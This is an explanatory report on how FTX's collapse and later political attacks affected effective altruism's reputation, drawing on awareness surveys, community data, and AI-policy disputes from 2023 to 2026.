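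FTX went bankrupt on 11 November 2022. Protos' *Sam Bankman-Fried needs favor from Trump after failed appeal* reports that FTX's customers had lost more than $8 billion, and that former deputies testified that Bankman-Fried had told them to use customers' deposits to cover shortfalls at Alameda. A Manhattan jury convicted him in November 2023 on two counts of fraud and five of conspiracy, and a judge later sentenced him to 25 years in prison. ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried loses appeal of fraud conviction in FTX case* (2026) reports that an appeals court upheld the conviction in June 2026, in the same week that he applied for a presidential pardon. Mediaite's *Sam Bankman-Fried’s Crypto Fraud Appeal Denied* quotes a Politico report that he was "still toxic to many lawmakers in Washington", so politicians still had a reason to avoid anyone they associated with him.

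### How many people have heard of effective altruism

A scandal can lower people's opinion of a movement only if they know the movement exists. Before FTX collapsed, Rethink Priorities had begun to estimate how many people had heard of effective altruism. Its estimates call for some care because it has close ties to the movement and has run surveys with the Centre for Effective Altruism. However, its estimates of awareness are much lower, and so less flattering to the movement, than those of an outside pollster.

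Rethink Priorities' *How many people have heard of effective altruism?* reports an April 2022 survey of 6,130 American adults. Respondents first ticked the terms they had heard of on a list of "effective altruism" and 19 unrelated items. Nothing on the list suggested that the survey was about charity, since that would have made the term's meaning easier to guess. About 19% ticked "effective altruism". Those people then rated their understanding of the term, explained it in their own words and said where they had come across it.

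Two researchers sorted the explanations by two standards. The permissive standard required an answer to suggest that the person had probably come across the movement, though a vague reference to finding effective charities was enough. The stringent standard required something that a person could hardly have guessed, such as using evidence to do the most good with one's donations or career. Only 6.7% of adults met the permissive standard, and 2.6% met the stringent one.

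Most of the others were probably not lying. People dislike seeming ignorant, and a phrase that combines two familiar words can sound like something they have heard. The words also suggest much of the meaning, and some participants wrote a fair definition while admitting that they had just worked it out. Some people who met even the stringent standard had not heard of the movement. Only 2.8% of all participants ticked "gastronomic realism", an obscure philosophical term on the same list, but 10.4% of those who met the stringent standard for effective altruism did. Rethink Priorities suspects that some of them had looked up a definition before answering.

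False claims matter most when very few people know the real thing. Suppose that 2% of adults have heard of effective altruism and all of them tick the box, but so do 10% of everyone else. The survey will then report

2% + 10% × 98% = 11.8%

and only about one in six of the people who ticked the box will really have heard of it. Asking more people would make this figure more precise but no more accurate.

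In 2023 the polling firm YouGov reported that 22% of Americans were familiar with effective altruism, based on a survey of 1,000 people. Rethink Priorities replied that this figure was very unlikely to be correct. In its own survey that October, 16% claimed to have heard of the movement, but follow-up checks cut this to about 3%, and the strictest check to about 1%. YouGov had also found that 81% of those who said they knew of the movement approved of it. If most of them did not really know of it, their approval was mainly a response to its pleasant-sounding name.

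Rethink Priorities has since measured awareness in two waves of a larger survey called Pulse, with 4,890 adults in 2024 and about 5,600 in 2025. The table compares the results.

| Survey | Say they have heard of it | Permissive standard | Stringent standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | 19% | 6.7% | 2.6% |
| October 2023 | 16% | about 3% | about 1% |
| July to September 2024 | 12% | 1–2% | under 1% |
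| February to April 2025 | 12% | 1–2% | under 1% |

The fall in measured awareness since 2022 may be due more to stricter checks than to people forgetting. By 2024, for example, the researchers were rejecting definitions that respondents had copied from elsewhere. They concluded only that awareness did not seem to have reliably risen since FTX failed, which is still surprising after a year of headlines and a criminal trial.

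Americans are much more familiar with the fraudster Sam Bankman-Fried than with effective altruism, the movement he supported. In early 2025, according to Rethink Priorities, 20% said they had heard of Bankman-Fried and 16% had heard of FTX, down two and three points respectively from the year before. Nobody checked these claims, but most are probably true, because only about 2% said they had heard of an invented person on the list. No more said they had heard of William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders. Millions of people therefore knew about the scandal but not its connection to effective altruism.

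National averages also understate awareness in the groups from which the movement recruits. In 2022, 11.7% of people with a graduate degree met the permissive standard, compared with 3.7% of those who had only finished high school. *Pulse 2024* mentions separate research suggesting that average awareness at elite American universities could be over 10%.

### What people think of it

Both waves of Pulse asked people who had heard of effective altruism what they thought of it. People who had not heard of it read a short description of its aims and main causes, including AI, and gave their opinion of that.

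| Group | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, stringent standard | 51% | 38% |
| 2024, permissive standard | 70% | 22% |
| 2024, read the description | 64% | 9% |
| 2025, either standard | 65–70% | 20–28% |
| 2025, read the description | 57% | 7% |

The 2024 figures are only weak evidence for one reader's suggestion that people like effective altruism less the more they know about it. Only 39 people met the stringent standard that year, so the 38% who were negative could easily have been 23% or 53% in a larger sample. The standard also brought in critics. Anyone who linked the movement to FTX met it automatically, because knowing of the link showed that they had come across effective altruism. Nine people mentioned FTX in their explanations. All nine had a negative opinion of effective altruism, and they made up more than half of the people with a negative opinion.

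Comparing people who knew of the movement with those who read the description also has problems. The first group was richer, better educated and more often male, and its members had formed their opinions from whatever they had heard. The second group was reacting to a few sentences that mentioned cost-effective charities but no scandals. The gap between 9% and 38% therefore does not measure how learning more changes people's opinions, which only a randomised experiment could show.

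The best evidence of harm from FTX comes from comparing people who had all heard of effective altruism. In 2025, those who met the stringent standard for having heard of the movement rated it 4.4 on average if they had also heard of FTX and 5.6 if they had not. Under the permissive standard, the averages were 4.5 and 5.5. Both gaps are too large to attribute to chance. But Rethink Priorities' *Pulse* acknowledges that some critics who mentioned the scandal may have already disliked the movement and welcomed a concrete example. People who follow financial news may also differ from others in ways that affect their view of a movement with roots in Silicon Valley.

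FTX is unlikely to explain why fewer people reacted favourably to the description in 2025 than in 2024, because those readers had not heard of effective altruism and fewer Americans remembered FTX by then. Most of the change was from positive to neutral, and it was greatest among Republicans, older people and those with less education. Positive reactions fell from 59% to 50% among Republicans and from 73% to 67% among Democrats, so some of the partisan gap existed well before the White House took any interest in the movement.

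Public worry about AI grew after the FTX collapse. In April 2023, 27% of American adults said that they did not worry at all about AI's effects on their lives and society. By the summer of 2024 this had fallen to 19%, while the share who worried at least a fair amount had risen from about 28% to 41%. The spread of ChatGPT and news coverage of AI probably contributed much more to this than any campaigner did. Worry might have grown faster without the scandal, but any harm the scandal did to the message was too small to stop the rise.

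### Members and students after the collapse

People inside the movement reacted much more strongly. In December 2022, 1,312 of them answered a survey that Rethink Priorities ran with the Centre for Effective Altruism (*FTX Community Response Survey Results*).

Some 31% of members had lost substantial trust in the movement's public figures or leaders, other than employees of FTX and Alameda. The crisis left 58% with concerns about the movement's central organisations, but only 25% with new concerns about its principles. Members thus distinguished fairly well between the ideas and the people and organisations promoting them. The most engaged members were more worried than others about organisations and leaders, but less worried about the principles. Presumably they knew more about who had worked with Bankman-Fried and had spent longer thinking about the ideas.

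Even so, 38% of respondents to the same survey said that the crisis had made them less likely to associate themselves publicly with effective altruism. A year later, Rethink Priorities' *Updates on community health survey results* found that 31% of 398 respondents had stopped referring to "EA" while still promoting its projects or ideas. It also found that 15% had stopped promoting the movement for a time and 6% had stopped for good.

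Satisfaction with the community fell too, though it stayed fairly high. On a scale from 1 to 10, the average was 7.26 in 2020 and 6.95 among people who answered soon after the collapse, according to *EA Survey 2022*. By the winter of 2023–24 it was 6.77. The later fall is hard to blame on FTX alone. People who explained their dissatisfaction cited the movement's choice of causes, its leaders and its lack of diversity about as often as scandals. Only 13% of those who gave reasons said FTX was a very important one.

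These surveys probably miss some of the damage, because people who had left in disgust were unlikely to fill in a questionnaire for members. But angry members who stayed may have been keener to answer than contented ones. The first survey took place within weeks of the bankruptcy, before allegations became public that people had warned the movement's leaders about Bankman-Fried's behaviour.

Students looked more like the general public. *How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?*, a collection of evidence by the Centre for Effective Altruism, concludes that the crash had not much affected attitudes towards the movement overall. In a survey on American campuses between November 2022 and February 2023, 233 students had heard of effective altruism. Only 13 of them (5.6%) mentioned FTX or Bankman-Fried when asked what the term meant or where they had heard it. In May 2023, organisers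 of university groups rated their worry about how their group was perceived on campus at 3.8 out of 10. Only two brought up FTX, and both said they had seen no effect.

One reader pointed out that a student who first heard of effective altruism in a philosophy class, and thought less of it after the bankruptcy, could have answered both questions in the student survey truthfully without mentioning FTX. A direct question about concerns or negative opinions would have identified more of these students. The survey also ended months before the trial put Bankman-Fried back in the news.

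### Fewer pledges and fewer donors

People's behavior after the collapse looks worse for effective altruism than their survey answers do. *How has FTX's collapse impacted EA?* (2023) gathered publicly available data on the movement's activity because its author thought earlier accounts were too reassuring.

Giving What We Can received about 70% fewer new giving pledges a month in 2023 than in 2022. The movement's newsletter went from gaining about 290 subscribers a month to losing about 150. EA Funds, a platform for giving to the movement's causes, opened in 2017, and its donor numbers were up year over year every month until December 2022, the first full month after the bankruptcy. By September 2023 it had about 20% fewer donors than a year before.

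The timing suggests that the FTX collapse was responsible, but not necessarily through its effect on reputation. The bankruptcy also eliminated a major source of money, some of which would have paid for advertising, events and staff to attract new people. The newsletter's public figures can't separate the two explanations because they gave only the net change. A rise in people unsubscribing would suggest disillusionment, while a fall in new subscriptions could simply mean less spending on outreach.

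The comparison with 2022 also makes the decline look somewhat steeper than it was. MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* had brought a lot of publicity that summer, and Giving What We Can did not repeat its January pledge drive in 2023. Even without January, the decline is still about 70%. Some parts of the movement held up well. 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good, later shared figures that showed no large effect from the collapse.

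Google searches suggest that reputation played some part. In early 2022, only one of the 19 searches most closely related to "effective altruism" was clearly negative. In the summer of 2023, eight of the 19 were, including "effective altruism cult", and four of those eight were directly about FTX. By then total searches had returned to roughly their old level, so probably fewer of the people looking up the movement were potential recruits.

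The evidence of a recovery is weaker than the evidence of a decline. AFP's article in Khaleej Times described the movement in 2026 as still growing, and Robinson of the Centre for Effective Altruism told the agency, "We're on an up right now". The article gives no numbers for the conference attendance he cited, nor for pledges, donors or members. Even if attendance rose, the movement could still be smaller than it might have been without FTX. The share of Americans who met either standard of awareness was the same in early 2025 as in 2024.

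### Lost partners and steady polls

Other reports of damage come from people's own dealings with outsiders. An organiser at EA Netherlands wrote that friendly organisations had openly refused to be publicly associated with the group because of its EA branding. The organiser was "almost certain" that the movement had lost credibility with people who mattered to it, especially in the United States. The organiser thought the trouble seemed to come mainly from supporters of faster AI development and left-wing critics online, so it is unclear how much was due to FTX.

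The organiser's testimony is good evidence that some partners stayed away, because a person who works to promote effective altruism has little reason to invent such refusals and is well placed to hear about them. It is poor evidence of how many did, since the organiser did not name the organisations or say how many others had been happy to cooperate. An organisation that wants to turn down a partner may also find the partner's brand a convenient excuse.

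The Centre for Effective Altruism had heard similar claims that people who work in policy were unusually "spooked". West guessed that these people were overestimating how much outsiders cared. Fundraisers said that a couple of large donors had become more cautious about funding efforts to build the movement, while others gave more to make up for the lost FTX money. Fundraising for particular causes seemed almost unaffected, so donors who were wary of being associated with the movement were apparently still willing to fund the causes it supports.

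These losses are compatible with the steady polls. Suppose 2% of the public know of effective altruism, half of them connect it with FTX, and 40% of that half turned against the movement as a result. Approval among all adults would fall by 0.4 percentage points (2% × 50% × 40%), which is too small to detect in a survey the size of Pulse, with its margin of error of about 1.3 points. Among foundation staff, AI researchers or congressional aides, nearly everyone might know of both the movement and its link to FTX. If 90% did, and 40% of those turned against the movement, approval in that group would fall by 36 points.

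Partnerships are more fragile than approval ratings because several people usually have to agree to them. For example, if an organisation's director, two board members and two main funders must all accept a public link with effective altruism, and each independently has a 10% chance of objecting, all five would agree only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). The organisation would therefore refuse about four times in ten, even though 90% of individuals would accept the link.

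Recruitment depends heavily on the members the scandal did reach. Only 7.7% of people in the movement first heard of it from one of its groups, while many others learned of it from friends, books, articles or blogs. When nearly a third of members stop using the name effective altruism, a student who has never heard of FTX may hear the movement's ideas from a friend without learning that there is a movement to join.

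## Policymakers and the effective altruism label, 2023 to 2025

Legislative aides, company directors and governors are much more likely than the general public to have heard of effective altruism, so polls of the whole public reveal little about them. Between 2023 and 2025, journalists and opponents repeatedly brought up the movement's name in AI disputes that such people had to settle. This use of the label is easy to document, and there is often evidence that it changed what people said in public, but evidence that it changed a decision is much harder to find.

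### AI fellows in Washington

On 13 October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* described how Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) paid for AI staff in government through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. As Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* explains, this young nonprofit trains people with technical expertise and helps them find one- or two-year posts in Senate offices, federal departments and think tanks.

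Politico reported that Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for the first group of Horizon fellows, and that more than a dozen AI fellows were now at work. The three senators closest to the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted to require companies to get a licence for advanced AI work, had a fellow who had come straight from OpenAI. Politico also reported that Open Philanthropy had given $97 million to a Georgetown University think tank, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), and more than $15 million that spring to the RAND Corporation. A RAND scientist, Jeff Alstott, said he had shared a licensing proposal with about 40 congressional staff. He asked the recipients of one email to keep it off the public internet, and RAND said this was because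 the proposal was not final.

The article also implied that the fellows were steering Congress's attention towards the risk of human extinction and away from bias, misinformation and privacy, and that the resulting rules would protect OpenAI and Anthropic. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and its main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, had invested in Anthropic. But Politico gave no example of a provision that a fellow had written or blocked. It relied on a web page's statement that fellows would help draft legislation, and on photographs of two fellows at a closed Senate forum.

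Open Philanthropy's spokesperson replied that it had played no active part in choosing, training or placing the fellows. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said the programme pursued no particular policies and did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks. Both noted that other organisations also fund fellows in Congress, which a 1970 law allows. Politico had found a 2022 document inviting candidates who shared Open Philanthropy's interest in global catastrophic risks. This makes the denials less convincing, but it does not prove that anyone screened applicants, because the document also welcomed "ideological diversity". Neither organisation would say how much of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy.

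Outlets on both the left and the right picked up the story. TYT (2023), a left-wing broadcaster, covered the "billionaire-backed network" the same day. The Daily Caller News Foundation, on the right, called the funder "left-wing billionaire-backed". Fortune (2023) described Open Philanthropy as "covertly wielding influence", although Politico had found several of the placements on Horizon's own website. A week later, Matsakis (2023) reported in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* that most of the city's new, well-funded AI think tanks had links to effective altruism.

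Senate offices responded to the article by playing down the fellows' importance. Blumenthal's spokesperson said the senator "makes his own, independent decisions", and Senator Todd Young's spokesperson said his fellow had "limited involvement in AI policymaking". Both statements may well be true, but the offices would have had no reason to make them if the article hadn't been published.

There is little sign that the offices changed whom they took on. By the end of 2025, Horizon said its programmes had helped more than 150 people into technology policy in three years, according to a review quoted in Longterm Wiki's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* reports that every fellow who finished the programme stayed in policy or public service, though Founders Pledge recommends the institute to donors and so has a reason to present it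 favourably. Horizon might have placed more people without the publicity, but the label clearly did not shut it out of Washington. In late 2025, the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* still introduced Horizon by its ties to the movement.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, five weeks after Politico's article, OpenAI's board dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. Semafor's *The AI industry turns against its favorite philosophy* (2023) counted three of the six directors as having "deep ties" to effective altruism. Helen Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy, and Tasha McCauley sat on the board of Effective Ventures, one of the movement's main institutions. Adam D'Angelo, the third, had looser ties: he had worked with Moskovitz at Facebook, sat on the board of Moskovitz's software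 company and had voiced similar worries about AI. Semafor thought a fourth director, OpenAI's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, was broadly sympathetic to the movement in his views. Two months before the dismissal, OpenAI had told a journalist that "none of our board members are effective altruists."

The board said only that Altman had not been consistently candid with it. Journalists had few other details, and many explained the dismissal by who the directors were. Roberts (2023), in *OpenAI’s crackup is another black eye for effective altruism*, linked the dismissal to FTX's failure the year before. McMillan and Seetharaman (2023), in *How Effective Altruism Split Silicon Valley—and Fueled the Blowup at OpenAI*, blamed the movement in their headline, and *The Sam Altman drama points to a deeper split* presented the affair as a clash between "doomers" and "boomers". Some of the movement's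 supporters accepted this explanation. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had given millions to groups linked to effective altruism, told Semafor that the crisis showed the "fragility of voluntary EA-motivated governance schemes".

Later accounts give a different reason for Altman's dismissal. OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. According to OpenAI's March 2024 summary of the review, the old board acted because it had lost trust in Altman, not out of concern about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. The firm found that the board had the right to dismiss him but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". OpenAI had just reinstated Altman, so its summary is better evidence that the directors did not panic about safety than that his conduct did not require his removal.

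Toner's account agrees with it on the loss of trust. In May 2024, Fortune (2024) reported her claim that Altman had lied to other directors to push her off the board after she co-wrote a paper that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with Anthropic's. She said the board was already seriously discussing whether to dismiss him.

The most detailed evidence came out in May 2026, when Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, report that Toner described "a pattern of behavior" concerning Altman's honesty and resistance to oversight. Sutskever confirmed that he had written a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* adds that Sutskever had been considering his concerns for about a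 year, and that former chief technology officer Mira Murati also testified that Altman did not always tell the truth. Altman denied being dishonest.

Complaints about Altman also came from senior colleagues without Toner's and McCauley's ties to the movement. The two directors' beliefs may still have affected how they responded. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports McCauley's testimony that doubts about the board's oversight were growing just as the stakes for AI safety were about to get much higher. A director who expects AI to become dangerous has more reason to dismiss an executive whose information she cannot trust. "Effective altruists panicked about AI" is a poor summary of the directors' response, but it would also be wrong to say that their views on AI played no part.

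The effective altruism label was probably not the reason Altman returned to OpenAI. Nearly all of the company's employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which would have left the directors in charge of an almost empty company. Sutskever said he signed the letter supporting Altman's return to keep the company from being destroyed. Toner and McCauley then left the board, but D'Angelo stayed. If a link to effective altruism had been enough to disqualify a director, he would have had to leave too, though his ties were the weakest of the three.

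The affair may have done more lasting damage to safety work through the choice of new directors. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI until the end of 2024, testified that the new members lacked their predecessors' safety experience. Nobody outside the company can tell whether it avoided people with that experience because of the effective altruism label or wanted experienced executives after a chaotic week.

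### California's SB 1047

California state senator Scott Wiener's Senate Bill 1047 would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), developers would have had to send safety plans to the state's attorney general and be able to switch off models they controlled, and they could have been liable if those models caused harm.

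The bill had three outside sponsors. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund had the clearest link to effective altruism, since it was the political arm of a research group that had received $5.2 million from Open Philanthropy. The other two were Encode Justice, a youth organisation, and Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on economic policy. Some opponents brought up the effective altruism link and dismissed the bill's supporters as doomers.

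The legislature passed the bill despite those attacks. The Senate vote in May 2024 was 32 to 1, according to California Compute, and Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* reported that the Assembly vote in August was 41 to 9. Both votes came less than a year after Politico's article and the OpenAI crisis.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models and so could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller models might prove just as dangerous. He also complained that it ignored whether a system was used in risky settings and imposed strict standards on even the most basic functions of the systems it covered. He wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems could do.

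None of these objections concerns the people behind the bill. Newsom did not mention effective altruism, the sponsors or their funders, and he called the bill "well-intentioned". He also agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and rejected the view that there was "no problem here to solve". He would probably not have endorsed the sponsors' main worry if he had wanted to discredit them as doomers.

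Later events cast some doubt on whether Newsom's veto message for SB 1047 gave his real reasons. In September 2025 he signed SB 53, another Wiener bill, which also singles out the largest developers and requires them to publish their safety protocols. If he had vetoed SB 1047 mainly because it left out smaller developers, he would have had the same reason to veto SB 53. The more important difference is probably that SB 53 requires less of companies.

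Industry pressure explains Newsom's veto of SB 1047 better than distrust of effective altruists does. Gluck (2024), in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*, reports strong resistance to the bill in Silicon Valley, including from OpenAI. The California Chamber of Commerce had urged a veto and thanked Newsom afterwards, saying the bill "would have stifled AI innovation". These opponents had money and jobs at stake in a state that, by Newsom's count, was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and they could persuade him without invoking the effective altruism label.

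In 2023, critics quoted in Politico warned that rules backed by effective altruists would entrench the leading AI companies, and named OpenAI as a likely winner. OpenAI's opposition to the most prominent bill that the movement's allies got through a legislature also weakens that charge, though a licensing system might still have helped the company.

### David Sacks and Anthropic

On 14 October 2025, David Sacks, Donald Trump's White House adviser on AI, made a similar accusation, saying that Anthropic had a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture means that a company shapes the rules of its industry to suit itself, often by making them too expensive for smaller rivals to follow. Sacks was responding to an essay by Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, who had called himself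 "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading (Lee, 2025, *Anthropic’s AI Principles Make It a White House Target*).

Sacks's post did not mention effective altruism. Nolan (2025) reports in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* that Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, soon shared one of Sacks's posts and described the "EA" and AI-safety lobby as traditional allies of the left, angry about their lost influence. Within a month, Sacks himself had gone from criticizing one company's lobbying to criticizing the movement. Roytburg (2025) reports in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* that in November he blamed Americans' distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of billionaires from the effective altruism movement.

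Clark called the original attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. A week later, Amodei (2025) replied more fully in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*. He pointed out that SB 53, which Anthropic had supported, exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption.

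SB 53's exemption for smaller companies is a good answer to the claim that Anthropic wanted to crush startups. Suppose that complying with a law costs any company $5 million a year. That is less than 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $7 billion, roughly Anthropic's annual rate at the time, but 5% for one that earns $100 million. Without an exemption, the law would give the larger company an advantage. With SB 53's exemption, the smaller one pays nothing. Anthropic could still benefit in other ways, for example if fear of AI made customers prefer a company known for caution.

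Much of Amodei's statement was about Anthropic's political allegiances. He agreed with Vice President JD Vance, praised Trump's AI plan, listed government contracts and said that the company hired from both parties. He had particular reason to mention hiring because The Daily Beast had listed several former Biden officials working for or advising Anthropic. He did not mention effective altruism. Sacks's charge thus changed what Anthropic said, or at least what it emphasized.

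Evidence that the charge changed any decision in those weeks is harder to find. California had already enacted SB 53. Sacks denied that he was targeting Anthropic and noted that the White House had recently approved its Claude app for government use. But he kept up the criticism, and Fortune (2026) reported that he was repeating the accusation of regulatory capture in August 2026.

### Why it is fair to ask who pays

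Critics can object to how effective altruists fund people in government without thinking that warnings about AI are false. David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, told Politico that fellows' backing should be fully disclosed. He asked readers to imagine a pro-Israel lobby paying for congressional foreign-policy staff through a seemingly separate foundation. Tim Stretton, of the Project On Government Oversight, went further, arguing that fellows should not work on issues where their funder has a policy interest.

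Defenders often reply that the arrangement is legal. In the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*, former White House adviser Ben Buchanan said that he had followed every ethics rule and that both Biden and Trump had used the 1970 law to hire AI experts. This defense answers an accusation of wrongdoing, but it does not help a senator judge how much to rely on a fellow's advice.

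Funding is relevant to that question even if it changed nobody's opinion. In September 2023, Alstott of RAND and the director of CSET testified to the same Senate panel about long-term risks from AI. Both institutions had received money from Open Philanthropy, and both say funders do not influence their findings. But a foundation can choose to fund people who already share its worries, and then their agreement with each other is partly a result of its choices. In that case, a senator who treated the two witnesses as fully independent would have raised their estimate of the danger too far.

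None of this shows that the witnesses were wrong. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that it is no argument against a serious risk that some rich people agree about it. He also disputed Sacks's account of public opinion, arguing that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, which are not what the billionaires talk about. The message tests described earlier, in which jobs ranked above extinction, support him. Legislators can also check some claims without trusting anyone, such as whether SB 53 exempts small companies, by reading the law.

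Anyone who discounts warnings about AI because of the money behind them should discount reassurances for the same reason. Gizmodo calls regulatory capture a real concern in AI and notes that Anthropic spent $910,000 on lobbying in the second quarter of 2025. It also cites a report that Silicon Valley firms had put more than $100 million into political committees to spread pro-AI messages before the 2026 elections. Sacks came to the White House from venture capital.

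A congressional office can protect itself by asking someone with a different funder, but this is difficult when few experts are available. Zwetsloot said government should ideally have its own permanent technical staff, so that fellowships like Horizon's would no longer be necessary. In September 2023, groups including Public Citizen and the American Civil Liberties Union held a briefing in Congress on the harms of existing AI. But Deborah Raji, a Berkeley researcher who shared their concerns, thought Open Philanthropy's network had far more money and was much better coordinated.

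## The Trump administration's campaign against effective altruism, autumn 2026

In 2025, White House advisers used the effective altruism label mainly to attack one company, Anthropic. In September 2026, the Defense Department used the label in a slogan, and a memo attacking the movement circulated among White House staff. In *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, Forlini (2026) interpreted the attacks as an attempt to discredit public anxiety about AI before it led to legislation. The administration feared that regulation would help China catch up, and that slower AI development would bring down a stock market that AI shares had driven up.

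### Earlier attacks

Much of the case against the movement was a year old. In September 2025, Fox News' *Meet the ex-Biden appointee* presented Jason Matheny, a former Biden official who runs the RAND Corporation, as a leader of effective altruism and a possible obstacle to Trump's AI plans. An unnamed former Defense Department official accused him of deliberately placing people with an "AI-doomerism worldview" in government. RAND rejected the label and said Matheny valued a wide range of views. But in 2017 he had told an effective altruism forum that members should take more government jobs, and that even fairly junior ones could have great influence.

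In early 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out over how the armed forces could use the company's AI. Dossier's *The Pentagon, Anthropic, and The Battle For AI Control*, a hostile commentary, described how Anthropic refused to let its AI be used in autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to cancel a $200 million contract, and Trump announced that federal agencies should stop using Anthropic's technology. Dossier blamed effective altruists who believed their moral calculations entitled them to overrule the government.

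Forlini quotes Hegseth as accusing the movement of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to "strong arm" the military. Forlini places the quotation beside statements from September 2026, but it fits the contract dispute better. If it dates from that dispute, Hegseth was complaining about limits on military use, not about warnings of human extinction.

### From a resignation to a slogan

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. He resigned on 8 September. IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* quotes his claim on X that the people building AI sincerely believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He added that executives expressed more fear in private than in public. He later told CNN that current models posed no risk of extinction, but that he feared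 a future system that could improve itself faster than people could supervise it.

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research (making AI systems do what people intend), publicly agreed with Coxon, supporting his account of his colleagues' fears. Hubinger put the chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10% and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. According to NDTV's *'AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End'*, he also said that the risk from present models was low.

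Coxon had also given up money to leave. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that he had spent four months at Anthropic and needed six for his shares to vest. That makes it hard to argue that he exaggerated AI's power in order to raise the company's value. But four months is a short time to judge a company, and he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors. The headline of Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) said he had spent three years at "the lab", but that was his total at both companies.

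On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The philosopher Peter Singer writes in *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz* that Amodei described the enormous benefits and possible harms of AI, and asked for slower development so that people could learn to control it. The Indian news agency ANI reported that he proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to placing outside evaluators inside the company. Sam Altman of OpenAI said he agreed about the pace and would match that commitment, and Elon Musk posted "Dario is right".

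Trump rejected the warnings two days later, on 14 September. *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* (Hindustan Times) reports that he said the only AI regulation the country needed was a "strong and smart president". He then phoned an event run by the podcast that David Sacks co-hosts, where Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, put him on speaker. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) quotes him as telling Huang that robots would not take over and that "the whole thing is a hoax".

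By the next day the Defense Department had posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X, over a picture of Trump saluting. In the post, the department promised that the United States would stay dominant in AI, but gave no reason to think the warnings were wrong. Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a deep-rooted and "pretty dystopian" ideology. Sacks, who had left his post as White House AI adviser in March to co-chair a technology advisory council, repeated his charge about a "Doomer Industrial Complex".

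The attacks continued for weeks. On 17 September, *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) reported that the administration was casting effective altruists as the enemy. The Economist's leader in the Hindustan Times reports a further Pentagon pledge that the country would "NEVER" be effective-altruist, and Hegseth's phrase "defective altruism". Media friendly to the administration also attacked the movement. Khaleej Times quotes the New York Post calling it a "wacky cult" and the Daily Caller calling it "The AI Doomsday Cartel".

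### The memo

On 24 September, Curi and Caputo (2026) described a memo that had begun circulating within the White House that week. They had obtained a copy and quoted parts of it in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*. A political adviser to Trump who did not work at the White House wrote the memo, though news outlets have since called it a White House memo.

The adviser wrote that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and put "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families, future hypothetical people over the living" and, finally, "possible machine minds over Americans". The memo also covered abortion, veganism and legal protections for digital minds, and mentioned Sam Bankman-Fried.

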